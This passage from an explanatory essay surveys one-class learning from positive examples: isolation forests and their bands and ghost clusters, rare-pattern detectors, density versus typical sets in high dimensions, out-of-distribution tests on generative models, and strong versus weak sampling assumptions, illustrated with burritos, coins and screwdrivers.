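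The middle of the gap gets the same score as 1.4, so it counts as more normal than 1.0, even though 1.0 is one of the examples. The points 4.8 and 9 get the same score as 4.4, and nine million would too. None of the scores is close to 1.

| Shortest path accepted | Accepted region | Examples accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | the whole line | 6 of 6 |
| 2.6 | 1.04 to 4.36 | 4 of 6 |
| 2.8 | 1.11 to 1.32 and 4.08 to 4.29 | 2 of 6 |

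Any threshold that accepts all six examples accepts every other point too. The same is true of every data set with one feature. A value on a straight line between two others is never below the lower of them, so the forest can reject part of a gap only by rejecting at least one of the examples beside it. It can reject distant points only by rejecting the outermost example on that side.

With more examples, a threshold can exclude the gap while rejecting a much smaller share of the examples. Suppose each of the two clusters has 500 evenly spaced examples and the gap between them is as wide as one cluster. A threshold that rejects only the four examples at the edges of the clusters then also rejects the whole gap and everything beyond the outermost examples.

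Subsampling and height limits change the path lengths of the examples, but the expected path length still follows a straight line between neighbouring examples. Each subsample gives straight lines between its own neighbours, and an average of straight lines is straight. If a tree stops before cutting a gap, everything in the gap ends up in the same part as the examples on either side. But small subsamples can make the gap look more normal. If each tree uses only three of the six points, the expected path is 1.500 for 1.0, 1.553 for 1.2, and 1.556 for 1.4 and the whole gap, so any threshold that accepts anything also accepts the gap.

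### New points and old ones

These results seem to conflict with the method's reputation for finding anomalies, largely because people often use it to find anomalies already in the training data. Training on an anomaly tends to produce cuts that separate it from the other examples, whereas a new point is scored using only cuts placed around other examples. The table compares the two cases by adding each test point in turn to the six examples.

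| Test point | Path length as a new point | Path length when in the training data | Shortest path among the other six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 | 2.64 | 2.50 | 2.82 |
| 4.8 | 2.49 | 2.46 | 2.59 |
| 9 | 2.49 | 1.47 | 3.06 |

Each test point has the shortest path of the seven once it is in the training data. This suggests a remedy for anyone who wants to use a forest for a conservative concept. They could add each candidate to every subsample and rebuild the trees before judging it, but they would have to build a new forest for every candidate.

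Zheng and colleagues found that the forest can miss anomalies even when they are in the training data. They compared it with a detector that scores each point by its average distance to its *k* nearest neighbours. Let *U* and *L* be the largest and smallest spacings between neighbouring normal points.

- **A single anomaly at one end.** The forest is certain to give it the shortest path if its distance from the nearest normal point is more than $U^2/L$. Below that, some data sets defeat the forest. The nearest-neighbour detector needs a distance of more than $U+(k-1)(U-L)/2$. For the six examples, these limits are 33.8 and, with *k* = 2, 3.8. The point 9 is only 4.6 away, and the forest picks it out anyway, so the first limit is a worst case.
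- **A single anomaly in the middle.** The distance the forest needs grows with the square root of the number of normal points. For the nearest-neighbour detector it grows with *k* instead.
- **A group of anomalies at one end.** The distance the forest needs grows with the square of the group's size. The nearest-neighbour detector needs a *k* much larger than the group.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the forest is less sensitive to anomalies in the middle but adapts better, because it doesn't require choosing *k*. They describe it as more cautious about reporting an anomaly. This caution makes the forest less suitable as a model of a conservative concept, because it accepts more.

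The exact formula does not carry over to several features. Zheng and colleagues show that with two features and four points, the expected path length is neither the sum of a left part and a right part nor the average of the path lengths for each feature separately. The discrepancies in their example are tiny (745/288 against 744/288), but they suggest that no general formula of this kind exists.

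### Bands and ghost clusters

Hariri, Carrasco Kind and Brunner (2018), in *Extended Isolation Forest*, coloured the plane by anomaly score for three simple two-feature data sets. The first was a round, normally distributed cluster centred on (0, 0). The scores should have depended only on distance from the centre, but the map showed bands of low scores running out from the cluster along both axes. A point near (4, 0) looked more normal than one near (3, 3), although both are about equally far from the centre. The bands appear because all the cuts are horizontal or vertical, and the many cuts that divide the cluster continue into the empty space beside it. By the projection argument above, the bands extend indefinitely.

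The second data set had clusters at (0, 10) and (10, 0). The bands crossed, producing two "ghost" clusters near (0, 0) and (10, 10), where there were no data. The first cut usually separates the real clusters. A vertical cut leaves (0, 0) with the cluster at (0, 10), which it matches on the horizontal feature, and a horizontal cut leaves it with the cluster at (10, 0), which it matches on the vertical feature. Either way, the point looks typical on one feature, and the forest needs many cuts to isolate it. A conservative concept should exclude such points, which combine ordinary values in a way that no example does.

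In the third data set, the points followed a sine curve. The forest treated them as one rectangular block and gave low anomaly scores to the empty spaces between the peaks.

### Sloping cuts

Hariri and colleagues first tried rotating the data by a different random angle for each tree. Every tree still has its bands, but they point in different directions and largely average out. The solution they preferred is the *extended isolation forest*, which makes every cut at a random slope. It draws a random direction **n** and a random point **p** within the range of the remaining examples, then sends **x** one way if

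$$(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{p})\cdot\mathbf{n}\le 0$$

and the other way if not. A sloping cut can slice off an empty corner, leaving no examples on one side, so a point in that corner is isolated at once. This cannot happen with cuts parallel to the axes, which always leave at least one example on each side. At full slope, every cut also involves every feature, so the forest does respond to a botulinum level that never varied in training.

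The bands and ghosts disappeared from the maps, and the space between the two clusters got higher anomaly scores than the clusters. To measure the improvement, Hariri and colleagues trained both forests on 2,000 points from each data set and then added 200 anomalies. The ranking measure in the table is the chance that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal point. The precision measure summarises, over all thresholds, the share of flagged points that are real anomalies. Both have a maximum of 1.

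| Data set | Ranking, standard | Ranking, extended | Precision, standard | Precision, extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cluster | 0.919 | 0.999 | 0.800 | 0.999 |
| Two clusters | 0.869 | 0.999 | 0.303 | 0.997 |
| Sine curve | 0.809 | 0.924 | 0.430 | 0.504 |

The ghost regions evidently reduced precision most, and sloping cuts recovered nearly all of the loss. Sloping cuts helped much less with the sine curve, where the concept is curved. Hariri and colleagues designed these data sets to expose the fault, so the gains on other data could be smaller.

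The extended forest keeps some of the standard forest's problems. With one feature, there is only one direction to cut, so the two forests are identical and all the results for the six-point example still hold. With more features, the score rises with distance from the data but eventually levels off, so a loose threshold still accepts points at any distance.

Later variants change the cuts in other ways, and Cao, Xiang and colleagues (2024) survey them in *Anomaly Detection Based on Isolation Mechanisms*. In *Deep Isolation Forest for Anomaly Detection*, Xu, Pang and colleagues (2022) found regions with misleadingly low scores in the maps of the standard forest and two of its extensions. Their method passes the data through neural networks with random, untrained weights and cuts the resulting spaces, where a straight cut can correspond to a curved one in the original measurements. In any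 of these forests, if few cuts cross a given direction, the resulting parts are long in that direction, so distant points fall in the same parts as examples. The choice of cut directions therefore affects which kinds of departure from the examples the forest will overlook.

Even without bands, the accepted region may fit the concept badly. Cuts parallel to the axes make it a union of boxes, some of them unbounded, and *Functional Isolation Forest* points out that such unions may approximate minimum volume sets poorly. The minimum volume set of a normal distribution, for example, is an ellipsoid.

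### Rare patterns

Siddiqui and colleagues, whose 2016 paper is the one that Taylor and colleagues cite on anomaly detection, developed a theory for detectors of this general type. A *pattern* is a region of the feature space, such as a box, and the user chooses a set $\mathcal H$ of patterns in advance. Each final part of an isolation tree is a pattern in this sense. Small patterns contain few instances simply because they are small, so the theory compares the probability *P*(*H*) of a pattern *H* with its probability *U*(*H*) under a reference distribution, usually a uniform one:

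$$f(H)=\frac{P(H)}{U(H)}.$$

A pattern *H* is *τ-rare* if *f*(*H*) is at most τ, and a point is a *τ-outlier* if it lies in at least one τ-rare pattern. The detector estimates *f*(*H*) from the training examples and flags a point if any pattern containing it has an estimate of at most τ + ε/2, where ε is a tolerance. The rare pattern also explains why the detector flagged the point.

A forest averages over many patterns, so several ordinary ones can outweigh a very unusual one. The rare-pattern rule rejects a point that fits even one rare pattern, which is much closer to what a conservative concept requires. In the six-point example, suppose the patterns are all intervals between 0 and 10 that are at least 0.5 long, the reference distribution is uniform over that range, and the rule rejects any point in an interval whose estimate is at most 0.2. The rule then rejects 2.7, because the interval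 from 1.5 to 3.9 contains no examples. It also rejects 4.8 and 9, and it accepts exactly the points from 1.0 to 1.4 and from 4.0 to 4.4.

The minimum length acts as a bandwidth. Without it, every new point would lie in some tiny empty interval, and the rule would accept only the six examples. With a minimum above 2.6, no empty interval would fit into the gap, and the rule would accept 2.7. *PIDForest*, by Gopalan, Sharan and Wieder, uses a closely related score, the minimum density of data over all the boxes that contain a point.

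Siddiqui and colleagues prove that with enough examples the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The detector flags every τ-outlier, and it accepts every point that lies in no pattern with *f*(*H*) ≤ τ + ε. Points in between can go either way. For a finite set of patterns, it is enough to have

$$n\ge\frac{2}{\varepsilon^2U_{\min}^2}\log\frac{2|\mathcal H|}{\delta}$$

independent examples, where $U_{\min}$ is the smallest reference probability of any pattern in the set. For an infinite set with VC dimension *V*, the sufficient number is

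$$n\ge\frac{256}{\varepsilon^2U_{\min}^2}\left(V\log\frac{256}{\varepsilon^2U_{\min}^2}+\log\frac8\delta\right).$$

The guarantee covers every point at once, including points that do not come from the distribution of instances, which is useful if a system will search for unusual objects that its classifier accepts. But the guarantee only concerns rarity, so however many examples there are, the classifier will accept a poisoned burrito that fits no rare pattern.

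For boxes in *d* dimensions, *V* is 2*d*, so if ε and $U_{\min}$ stay fixed, doubling the number of features slightly less than doubles the sufficient number of examples. That number also depends heavily on $U_{\min}$, which the summary versions of the theorems leave inside a constant. With δ = 0.05, ε = 0.5 and $U_{\min}$ = 0.1, the bound is about 8,500 examples for a set of 1,000 patterns and about 24 million for boxes in ten dimensions. A box that covers half the range of each of ten features has a reference probability of 1/1,024. Including boxes that small multiplies the bound by more than 10,000, and including boxes of every size makes it infinite.

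In practice the detectors needed far less data. Siddiqui and colleagues generated random boxes with forests of 250 trees, limited to a depth of 1, 4, 7 or 10 cuts, and estimated each box's probability from between 16 and about 33,000 training points. On three benchmark data sets with 9, 10 and 50 features, accuracy levelled off at around 1,024 points, and the number of features made little difference. The training points included the same small share of anomalies as the full data, so the experiments did not test learning from positive examples alone.

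Scoring each point by its rarest pattern matched or beat the isolation forest's score on two of the three data sets and did slightly worse on the third. Averaging *f*(*H*) over the patterns was usually worse than either, which Siddiqui and colleagues attribute partly to common patterns outweighing the rare ones. The choice of patterns seemed to matter at least as much as the scoring rule. On the forest-cover data, trees with a single cut gave the best results under all three scores. More complex boxes picked out other rare combinations, but these were apparently not labeled as anomalies in the benchmark.

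## Is the most probable instance a normal one? High density against typical sets

Density level sets and minimum volume sets accept the densest points first, so they would reject the most probable point last, as if it were the most normal. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) argues that when there are many features, the densest region may contain almost no instances. The paper describes a normal distribution over images, centred on a plain grey one. The grey image has the highest density, but samples from the distribution never look anything like it. A system that makes whatever its classifier scores highest would make the grey image every time.

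### A hundred tosses and a hundred features

Suppose a coin has a 0.9 chance of landing heads and we toss it 100 times. The most likely sequence is all heads, with a probability of $0.9^{100}$, or about 1 in 38,000. Any particular sequence with 10 tails is $9^{10}$ (about 3.5 billion) times less likely. But about 17 trillion sequences have 10 tails, and only one has none. The number of tails is between 5 and 15 about 94% of the time, so someone who had watched a few hundred such sequences would be right to find all heads strange.

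An object with 100 independent features, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, follows a standard Gaussian in 100 dimensions. The density at distance *r* from the centre is proportional to $e^{-r^2/2}$, so it is highest at the centre. The squared distance is the sum of 100 squared features that average 1 each, so a typical sample lies about 10 from the centre. About 95% of samples lie between 8.6 and 11.4. The density at the centre is $e^{50}$ (about 5 × 10²¹) times the density at a distance of 10, yet the chance that a sample lands even within 5 of the centre is about 1 in 10¹⁵.

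This happens because a thin shell of radius 10 has $2^{99}$ (about 6 × 10²⁹) times the volume of an equally thin shell of radius 5. The density is only 2 × 10¹⁶ times lower in the outer shell, so that shell holds far more of the probability.

### The typical set

Information theory has a name for the outcomes that do turn up. Let $x_1,\dots,x_n$ be independent draws from a distribution *p*, and let *H* be its *entropy*, the average value of $-\log p(x)$. The *typical set* contains every sequence that satisfies

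$$H-\varepsilon\;\le\;-\frac1n\log p(x_1,\dots,x_n)\;\le\;H+\varepsilon$$

for a chosen small ε. The *asymptotic equipartition property* is the theorem that the middle quantity converges to *H* as *n* grows. For any ε above zero, the typical set therefore has a probability of more than 1 − ε once *n* is large enough. This follows from the law of large numbers, because the middle quantity is an average of *n* independent terms with mean *H*.

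For the coin, *H* is 0.469 in base-2 logarithms. The middle quantity is 0.152 for all heads and rises by 0.0317 with each tail. With ε = 0.16, the typical set contains exactly the sequences with 5 to 15 tails.

A single object can count as a long sequence if it has many independent features, because its log-density is then a sum of many separate terms. For a standard Gaussian with *d* features, Nalisnick and colleagues show that the condition for one point, in natural logarithms, becomes

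$$\tfrac12\left|\,d-r^2\right|\le\varepsilon .$$

This describes a hollow shell around the radius $\sqrt d$. The centre is outside it.

### In defence of density

By the measure of tightness used so far, the density set always wins. The table compares the two kinds of set at equal probability.

| | Smallest set | Typical set |
|---|---|---|
| Coin, 93.6% of the probability | all sequences with up to 14 tails, and some with 15 | 5 to 15 tails |
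| Number of sequences | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | 3.1 × 10¹⁷ |
| Gaussian, 95% of the probability | ball of radius 11.15 | shell from 8.51 to 11.30 |
| Relative volume | 1 | 3.6 |
| Accepts the most probable point? | yes | no |

The shell has a larger volume than the ball even though it is hollow. Its hole takes up less than a trillionth of the space inside its outer surface, so leaving out the hole barely reduces the volume, and the shell has to extend slightly further out than the ball to make up for the probability the hole contained.

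For long sequences, the two kinds of set have the same size in a looser sense. Every typical sequence has a probability of at least $2^{-n(H+\varepsilon)}$, and the total cannot exceed 1, so there are at most $2^{n(H+\varepsilon)}$ of them. Now let *B* be any set with a probability of at least 1 − δ. It must share a probability of at least 1 − δ − ε with the typical set, and no typical sequence has a probability above $2^{-n(H-\varepsilon)}$. So *B* contains at least

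$$(1-\delta-\varepsilon)\,2^{n(H-\varepsilon)}$$

sequences. Both sizes are therefore about $2^{nH}$, to first order in the exponent. Nalisnick and colleagues concede the point themselves, citing the standard textbook by Thomas Cover and Joy Thomas. The ratio of the sizes can still be large, as the 3.6 in the table suggests, but it is always in favour of the density set.

So choosing between them means choosing which unlikely points to admit. The coin's typical set has about 300 million billion sequences, and including the sequences with fewer than 5 tails adds about 4 million. If non-instances are spread uniformly, as Tax assumed, almost none of them will be among those 4 million. But a system that searches for the highest density will choose all heads, which is one of the added sequences.

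### Small, cold, crystalline burritos

The same objection appears in the comments on *Learning a concept using only positive examples*, an alignment post about a system that prints burritos atom by atom. A commenter suggested making burritos with low information content given some good recipes, since a fancy burrito seems much simpler to describe than one full of nanobots. Low information content here means high probability. The reply was that this fails because most of the information in a burrito is heat. Under almost any distribution, the burritos with the least information "will be small, cold, crystalline ones".

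A warm burrito is like a sequence with 10 tails because its atoms could be in any of an enormous number of arrangements, so each exact arrangement has a tiny probability. A crystal at low temperature has far fewer arrangements, and a small one has fewer still. The post finds a related fault in searching for a simple set of good burritos from which the examples could have been drawn uniformly. Regions of low entropy contain few burritos, so including them barely enlarges the set, just as filling the hole in the Gaussian shell adds little volume.

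Something similar happens with images. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, searched for the densest images under diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. Depending on how much noise remained when the search began, they got blank images, cartoon-like drawings or blurry pictures, although the training data contained no cartoons. The images they found almost always had a higher density than ordinary samples, and blurring a photograph of a face always raised its density. Across faces with different amounts of blur, density had a 97% correlation with how little information the image contained, measured by compressed file size.

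The reply about burritos also suggested measuring the complexity of the whole process that makes them instead of the information in a single burrito. One could write the learned distribution as a program with random steps and allow only simple modifications to that program. The heat would then add no complexity, because the original program already produces it.

### What is a pretty average screwdriver?

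Asking for an average screwdriver may be less safe than it seems, because with 100 independent features, a screwdriver that is average in every one is unlike any that a factory has ever produced. Whether this matters depends on what kind of variation is missing. A screwdriver without scratches and small manufacturing errors is probably a good one, but removing the thermal motion of its atoms changes what kind of object it is. The density also depends on how we choose to measure the features, as a later section explains.

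Distance-based methods will also accept the perfectly average screwdriver. Two typical samples from the Gaussian are about 14 apart, but the centre is only 10 from each. With 1,000 examples, the centre is about 7.8 from its nearest example, while a new typical instance is about 11.4 from its nearest. Any union of balls around the examples that is wide enough to accept most new instances will therefore accept the centre too.

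The typical set excludes the centre, but it admits worse things. A screwdriver that is exactly average in 99 features and 10 standard deviations from average in the last is at distance 10 from the centre. Its log-density therefore equals the average, so the typical set accepts it, as it does the ball in the table. To catch the screwdriver, we have to measure something other than density. Morningstar, Ham and colleagues (2020), in *Density of States Estimation for Out of Distribution Detection*, plot several measurements of 100,000 draws from a 100-dimensional Gaussian, including the largest feature of each draw. This is usually around 2.5, and the highest value among all the draws is likely to be only a little over 5, so a screwdriver with a value of 10 would stand out.

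If an "average" burrito is one that resembles a burrito picked at random, the obvious way to get one is to pick at random. *Learning a concept using only positive examples* starts by proposing to learn the distribution of the training burritos, draw one from it, and print it. The result is almost certain to be typical in every respect that the learned distribution gets right. This can fail when the printer can make only some burritos, because those few may be very strange. The post's measure of unnaturalness, discussed in the section on false acceptance, addresses this problem.

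### A test for typicality

Nalisnick and colleagues had a more practical problem. A *deep generative model* is a neural network that learns a distribution from examples, and many such models can compute or approximate the density of any input. Earlier work had found that a model called Glow, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, gave a higher density to photographs of house numbers than to its own training images. It never generated anything like a house number. This looked like the all-heads sequence, so they proposed to test for typicality instead of high density:

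1. Estimate the entropy as the average of −log *p* over the training images.
2. For a batch of *M* new images, compute the average of −log *p* and take its distance from that entropy.
3. Draw many batches of *M* images from held-out data of the training kind, and find the distance that 99% of them stay within.
4. Reject the new batch if its distance is greater.

The test is two-sided, so it can reject a batch for being too probable. The table shows the share of foreign batches the test rejected when using Glow. It wrongly rejected at most 2% of batches of the same kind as the training data.

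| Trained on | Tested on | *M* = 2 | *M* = 10 | *M* = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | house numbers | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| clothing | handwritten digits | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet photographs | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |

The test works well on large batches but poorly on pairs. Averaging over a batch of 25 makes the spread of the average five times narrower, so even a small shift in density can be detected. A burrito maker can't average this way, because it has to judge each burrito separately. The test failed even on large batches when another kind of model was trained on clothing. The densities of letters matched those of clothing almost exactly, and the test rejected only 1% of letter batches at every size.

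For single points, the test relies on the log-density varying little between instances. This holds for the Gaussian because its features are independent, but the pixels of a photograph are not. In *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025) found that the log-probabilities of ImageNet photographs cover a broad range, with dense textures at the low end and sparse images at the high end. Two networks trained on separate sets of images gave almost identical probabilities, so they doubt that the range is an accident of one network. If they are right, a narrow band around the entropy would reject many ordinary photographs, and a band wide enough to accept them would exclude little.

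### Is the distribution strange, or is the model wrong?

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, argue that the typical set is an arbitrary choice. To apply their argument to our coin, we can replace one sequence in the typical set, such as 90 heads followed by 10 tails, with the all-heads sequence. The new set is the same size and has a higher probability, so the typical set is not special for being small and holding nearly all the probability. Its only distinctive property is that its members are about equally probable, and Zhang et al. see no reason why a detector should need that.

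I find the swap convincing, but it doesn't explain why all heads looks odd. It looks odd because it has no tails, whereas ordinary sequences all have about the same share of them. For a coin, the log-probability happens to track that share, but for other objects it may track a property that nobody cares about.

Zhang and colleagues also doubt that house numbers have a high density under the true distribution of CIFAR-10 images. They argue that nobody would expect to draw a house number from that distribution, however long they kept drawing. They admit that this cannot be tested, but if it is true, the correct density is zero and the model is wrong. They show how small the error could be. Suppose the true distribution is uniform over a million images, and a model moves 1% of the probability to 10,000 others. Each of the others now has a probability of 1 in a million, while each true image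 has only 0.99 in a million. The model therefore gives all 10,000 a higher probability than any true image, but it generates one of them only 1% of the time, and its average log-probability on true images falls only from −13.82 to −13.83.

On this view, when the typicality test works, it works by correcting for a known error. If a model gives foreign images too much density, unusually high density becomes a warning sign. There is then no particular reason to use the test on a model without that error.

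Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, offer a third explanation. The average log-density that a model *p* gives to data from a distribution *q* splits into two parts:

$$E_q[\log p(x)]=-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)-H(q).$$

The first part is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how badly *p* fits *q*, and the second is the entropy of *q*. For our coin, a source that produces only heads has a divergence of 15.2 bits and zero entropy, so its average is −15.2. The coin itself has zero divergence and an entropy of 46.9 bits, so its average is −46.9. The wrong source has the higher average because it is more predictable. This can happen even with a perfect model, so it does not require Zhang and colleagues' estimation error, though it does not rule out such errors.

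### Where the dispute stands

Researchers still use typicality. *SCOPED* (2025) applies it to single images, with a threshold calibrated on data like the training data. *Trust The Typical* (2026) treats language model safety as a question of typicality. Its method learns what safe use looks like from curated examples, which is very close to learning a conservative concept.

*The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) gives the clearest recent measurements for single images. The table uses the same ranking measure as for the isolation forests, where 1 is perfect and guessing scores 0.5. CelebA is a set of photographs of celebrities.

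| Trained on | Foreign images | Low density | Typicality | Noise test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | house numbers | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.671 |
| CelebA | house numbers | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.986 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.986 |

Typicality corrects the worst failures of density, but it does worse than guessing on the second row and slightly worse than density on the last. In the first row, its false rejections included simple CIFAR-10 pictures with plain backgrounds, which it rated among the most anomalous images. The low scores show that it also makes many false acceptances.

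Bomatter and colleagues devised the noise test in the last column. Their model turns each image into a list of 3,072 numbers, which should look like independent draws from a standard normal distribution if the image is ordinary. The test checks whether the numbers have the right spread and no repeating patterns. It would reject both of our problem screwdrivers, because neither a hundred zeros nor 99 zeros and a 10 looks like a hundred normal draws. The test can go wrong on genuine images, because large patches of plain background leave traces in the numbers. But it supports the criticism in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) that typicality and its main rivals reduce everything a model has learned to one or a few numbers.

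The problem may be rare with fewer features. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, tested plain density on 47 data sets of ordinary measurements, most with fewer than 100 features. It had the best average ranking score of 14 methods, at 0.86, which they attribute to the lower dimension and to features that are less correlated than pixels. Their definition of failure is lenient, since it requires most other methods to clearly beat density. On a data set about yeast, the anomalies tended to have higher densities than the normal points, but this did not count as a failure because most of the other methods also did badly. The study also tested only anomalies that somebody had collected, not points found by searching for the highest density.

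## Must the examples be a fair sample?

Density methods use how often something appeared in training to measure how well it belongs. This makes sense if the training examples are a fair sample of future instances, but people rarely collect them that way. A factory records its machines at whatever speed they usually run, and someone teaching an AI about burritos may buy them all from one shop. Tax and Duin argue that a boundary method can handle this because its examples only need to cover the legitimate area, in any proportions.

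If the examples need not be a fair sample, collecting them becomes much easier. Suppose a machine spends 1% of its time at some unusual speed. A random sample of 100 recordings has a 37% chance of missing that speed, but an engineer who chooses the speeds can cover it with a few recordings.

### The water pump

Tax and Duin tested the idea on a water pump. They described each recording by 64 spectral features, which measure how strongly the pump vibrates at different frequencies. They made five training sets, each of which sampled the pump's speeds and loads differently, and compared five methods, including support vector data description (SVDD) and several density estimates. They scored each method by an integrated error, which combines the results at many thresholds into one number.

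SVDD beat the density estimates in almost all the cases where the sampling was uneven. Every method did worst when the training set contained only one speed. This fits the claim, since recordings at a single speed do not cover the legitimate area or show what a healthy pump sounds like at another speed.

The comparison may understate how well the Parzen (kernel) density performs, because its error curve did not span the whole range of thresholds and Tax and Duin extended it by assuming the worst case. Density estimation is also difficult with 64 features, even when the sample is fair, so the advantage of SVDD may not come entirely from its tolerance of uneven sampling.

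### Slack brings the frequencies back

To isolate the effect of sampling, suppose that the upper three values in the six-point example, 4.0, 4.2 and 4.4, each appear 30 times, while the lower three still appear once each. There are now 93 examples, but they have the same six values as before.

| Method | Accepted region |
|---|---|
| Balls of radius 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.9 and 3.5 to 4.9 |
| Kernel density, bandwidth 0.2, holding 95% | 3.61 to 4.79 |
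| One-class support vector machine, ν = 0.04 | 1.0 to 1.4 and 4.0 to 4.4 |
| The same, ν = 0.05 | the single point 1.2, and 4.0 to 4.4 |
| The same, ν = 0.1 | 4.0 to 4.4 |

The density method drops the whole lower cluster, because that cluster holds only 3% of the estimated probability and the method may leave out 5%. The repetitions don't affect the balls. The same is true of the support vector machine (with a Gaussian kernel of width 0.5), but only while ν is below about 0.043. Above that, the support vector machine starts to leave out the rare examples, because each excluded example adds the same penalty and the lower cluster has only three.

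So the claim is true of a boundary method that must include every example. If the method can leave some out, frequency matters again, and the method excludes the rarest legitimate instances first.

Even with a perfect boundary, estimating the rate of false rejection still requires a fair sample. Suppose a detector rejects 2% of healthy recordings at the pump's usual speed and 20% at a second speed, which the pump uses 1% of the time. A test set divided equally between the two speeds gives a rate of 11%, but the rate in use will be about 2.2%.

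### Strong and weak sampling

How the examples were chosen also affects what they are evidence for. Psychologists and learning theorists distinguish two cases. Under *strong sampling*, someone draws the examples from the concept, as when a cook hands over five burritos. Under *weak sampling*, someone picks objects without regard to the concept and then finds out whether they belong to it.

The difference shows up in Bayes' rule, by which the probability of a hypothesis after seeing the examples is proportional to its prior probability times its likelihood (the probability of the examples if the hypothesis is true). Let *h* be a hypothesis about which objects belong to the concept, and let |*h*| be the number of objects it accepts. Under strong sampling, if each of those objects is equally likely to be drawn, any particular one has a probability of 1/|*h*|. For *n* independent draws, all accepted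 by *h*, the likelihood is

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n\mid h)=\frac{1}{|h|^n}.$$

A hypothesis *h* that rejects any of the examples has a likelihood of zero. Under strong sampling, where the examples are drawn at random from the concept, the smaller of two hypotheses that fit has the higher likelihood, and its advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples, *n*. This is the *size principle*. Under weak sampling, the chance of picking an object does not depend on *h*, so all hypotheses that fit have the same likelihood and differ only in their prior probability.

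In the number example from the first section, the positive examples were 3, 5, 13 and 19. There are nine odd numbers from 3 to 19, so the odd-number rule has a likelihood of 1/9⁴, or 1 in 6,561. There are seven primes in that range, so the prime rule has a likelihood of 1/7⁴, or 1 in 2,401. Strong sampling therefore favours the primes over the odd numbers by a factor of 2.7. But it also favours the bare list of four numbers over the primes by a factor of 9.4, so a learner will accept 7 or 11 only if its prior favours the primes over the list by more than that. If ten draws had produced only these four numbers, the factor would be 269, and the learner would have good reason to doubt that 7, 11 and 17 belong.

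In Arbital's version of the game, though, the guesser chooses which numbers to ask about. This is weak sampling, so the four positive answers are no more evidence for the primes than for the odd numbers. Anyone who still prefers the primes must be relying on a prior or on caution.

The same question applies to one-class methods. If the instances are spread uniformly over a region *A*, the likelihood of *n* examples inside it is 1/μ(*A*)ⁿ, so the smallest permitted region that covers them all has the highest likelihood. Under strong sampling, the examples are therefore evidence for a tight boundary, but under weak sampling a tight boundary is only a precaution, which can still be sensible if false acceptances do serious harm.

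In the six-point example, the significance of the gap can depend heavily on how the examples were sampled. Under strong sampling, the six examples favour the two short intervals over the single long one by (3.4/0.8)⁶, or about 5,900 to 1. This ratio overstates the case against 2.7, because we chose the two intervals after seeing the examples, and a reasonable prior would spread its probability over many such pairs. But if an engineer decided to take three measurements near 1.2 and three near 4.2, the factor is 1, because the gap reflects only where the engineer chose to measure.

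### How fair is fair enough?

Real examples seldom fit a sampling assumption exactly. *Learning a concept using only positive examples* looks for a simple set of good burritos and assumes that the training burritos are uniform samples from it, which the post calls an "overly strong sampling assumption". A variant assumes that the samples come from a prior that gives simpler objects more probability, restricted to the set. The post considers this assumption too strong as well, and unlikely to give reasonable results.

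The objection seems right. If a cook made all five burritos with the same cheese, a learner that treats them as independent draws will become confident that burritos require that cheese. Navarro, Dry and Lee describe the same mistake with beer in *Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization*. Someone whose first four beers are Australian, with 4.5% or 4.6% alcohol, might infer that all beers contain between 4% and 5%. But two of the four are the same brand, and all four are served in similar bars, so they amount to perhaps one or two independent samples. A Belgian beer with 8.5% alcohol should therefore not be very surprising.

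They propose a compromise in which each example is strongly sampled with probability θ and otherwise carries no information about the size of the concept. An example that fits *h* then has the likelihood

$$\frac{1-\theta}{|X|}+\frac{\theta}{|h|},$$

where |*X*| is the number of possible objects. A θ of 1 gives strong sampling and a θ of 0 gives weak sampling. A little strong sampling goes a long way. With the numbers from 1 to 100 and θ = 0.2, the four examples still favour the primes over the odd numbers by a factor of 2.1, compared with 2.7 for pure strong sampling. With enough data, any θ above zero leads to the same region in their model, so the choice matters most when examples are few, as they probably would be for a conservative concept.

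### What people do

People learn most of their concepts from a few positive examples, so they might be expected to know how to handle this. Navarro and colleagues asked 22 students to judge, for example, at which temperatures a bacterium could survive, given some temperatures at which it did. They then added examples, often without extending the range. Under strong sampling, people should become more reluctant to generalise beyond the range as examples accumulate. They did, but their average estimates fell by only 2.3 percentage points. In a second experiment with 20 people, the fall was 3.0 points. The best-fitting θ varied widely between individuals but was usually small.

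In the second experiment, some participants read that a local guide had given them delicious fruit, and others read that they had gathered the fruit more or less at random. This made no detectable difference. Navarro and colleagues suspect the hint was too subtle.

A more direct manipulation does have an effect. Xu and Tenenbaum reported in 2007 that people generalise a new word more narrowly if a teacher picks the examples than if they pick the same examples themselves. Lewis and Frank, in *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning*, ran the experiment five more times. Participants saw three objects with the same shape and pattern, labelled with a new word such as "wug", and then judged whether an object with the same shape but a different pattern was also a wug. Only two of the five replications found a statistically significant difference, but the difference was in the same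 direction in all five. The effect seems real but moderate, since pooling the replications with the original studies gave a standardised effect of 0.53, about a third of the 1.49 in the original study of adults.

Helpful teachers choose examples to make a point, so their examples may not be a fair sample. People tend to generalise a property more readily from varied examples than from similar ones. Hayes, Navarro and colleagues (2019) found in *The diversity effect in inductive reasoning depends on sampling assumptions* that this tendency depends on believing that a helpful person selected the examples.

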